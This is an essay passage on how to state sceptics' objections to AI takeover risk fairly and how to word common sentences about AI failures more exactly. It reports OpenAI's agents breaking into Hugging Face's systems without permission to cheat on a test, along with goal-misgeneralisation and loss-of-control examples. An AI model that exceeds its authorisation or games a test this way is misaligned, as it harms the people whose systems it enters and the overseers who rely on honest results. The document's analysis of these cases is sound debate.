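> Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. People often want power because their ancestors competed for it. An AI system has no such ancestors, and developers choose which systems to keep, much as breeders choose dogs. Someone could still build a dangerous system on purpose, or give one a bad goal by accident. But there is no reason to expect a machine to start wanting power just because it becomes more intelligent.

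Boudry has conceded that an AI without humanlike motives could do terrible things, so a version of the objection that omits the sentence about bad goals would misrepresent him. Including that sentence doesn't weaken the objection, which is about where a desire for power comes from. It also makes it harder for a proponent to reply with the paperclip machine and think that settles the matter.

For the objection that a competent system would not misread its instructions:

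> A machine able to outwit humanity would have to be very good at working out what people mean. Anyone who asks it to keep the water behind a dam at a steady level doesn't want it to flood the town, and a system that couldn't see this wouldn't be clever enough to threaten the world. Language models can already follow such instructions sensibly, and companies are training them to act on what people mean rather than building the literal-minded genius of the old stories.

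This is stronger than the argument Pinker made in 2019, because it includes the claim that developers train models to act on what the models understand. Without that claim, a proponent can reply that knowing what someone wants isn't the same as doing it. A writer can fairly improve an opponent's argument but shouldn't attribute the improvement to the opponent. Barnett, whose writing on GPT-4 suggested this addition, wouldn't accept the whole paragraph, because he doesn't claim that the success of current training proves smarter systems will be easy to align.

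A critic who expects people to catch a wrong goal and correct it could say:

> Developers will sometimes give AI systems bad goals, just as engineers have put flaws into every other technology. But organisations try out a system on small jobs before they trust it with large ones, and a bad goal will usually cause visible trouble while the stakes are low. Automatic limits can often work where people would react too slowly. Good security and backup systems also help, whatever the AI is trying to do. A catastrophe would need all of these protections to fail, and there is no good evidence yet that this is likely.

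In the forecasting project, one concerned participant summarised a similar argument by saying that dangers "will be apparent before they reach critical levels". This summary covers noticing trouble but leaves out protections that work even when nobody notices it. One of the sceptics had complained that AI experts underrate "very good but not perfect guardrails". A proponent who shows that some wrong goals are hard to detect has therefore answered only part of the objection.

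The last objection is that real failures are mostly breakdowns:

> People have lost benefits, jobs and visas because of AI products that didn't do what their sellers promised. Experiments suggest that even advanced models become less consistent the longer they work, so their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a secret goal. Taking over the world would require a system to stick to a plan through many steps. Regulators should find out whether the systems on sale work before they ask what a perfectly working one might do.

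No single critic has made this whole argument. Raji and colleagues would probably support the first and last sentences. Hägele and colleagues supplied the evidence about consistency, but they think their results make research on misspecified objectives more important, so they might not accept the conclusion. Citing each group for its own part would be fairer than speaking of "critics who think AI is too unreliable to be dangerous", since neither has said quite that.

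### Three common sentences

"AI will not turn evil" is a reasonable reply to someone who expects AI to behave as it does in *The Terminator*, but it doesn't answer the wrong-goal argument, which doesn't depend on AI turning evil. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people expect AI to become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies". Bostrom and Pinker could both agree that this is a misconception. The reply is also a little too confident, because some researchers think that models trained on human writing could pick up malicious behaviour from it.

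A more exact version would be "Becoming more intelligent won't make an AI system hate people, but a system with the wrong goal could still do great harm." A critic who doesn't accept the second half can change it to "and if it had a harmful goal, its developers would probably notice in time". People on the other side can dispute either version, but they have little to dispute in the original, because hardly any of them believe that AI will turn evil merely by becoming clever.

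The sentence "it only did what it was told", which people used about the Hugging Face intrusion, is right to reject the idea of a machine with secret ambitions. It also reminds listeners that people set the task. But it doesn't say who told the system what, and the answer varies from case to case:

| Case | What "told" refers to | More exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener's bottle factory | The target in the program | "It made as many bottles as it could, as its program required, and the owner had chosen the wrong target." |
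| The CoinRun system | The behaviour that training had rewarded | "It kept running to the right, which had always earned points in training, and ran past the coin." |
| OpenAI's agents | The test they were trying to pass | "They broke into another company to try to pass OpenAI's test, although their instructions didn't allow it." |

The original sentence is nearly true of the factory. It is misleading about the CoinRun system, because nobody told that system to run to the right. It is false of OpenAI's agents if "told" means "instructed". Using it for all three makes very different mistakes sound like the same harmless obedience.

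"It went rogue" makes clear that a system did something nobody had authorised, which "it only did what it was told" leaves out. But it can also suggest that the system turned against its makers, and it omits what they did to let this happen. In most cases a writer can replace it with a plain description of the action and its apparent purpose: "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without permission, in an attempt to cheat on a test." A writer who also wants to blame the company can add, "OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble and let the testing continue."

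The word also doesn't indicate scale, since people use it both for an agent that deletes the wrong file and for one that takes over the world. Stix and colleagues offer three useful labels. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a deviation. Someone who thinks it was more than halfway to a takeover can accept that label and still argue that the next such event will be worse.
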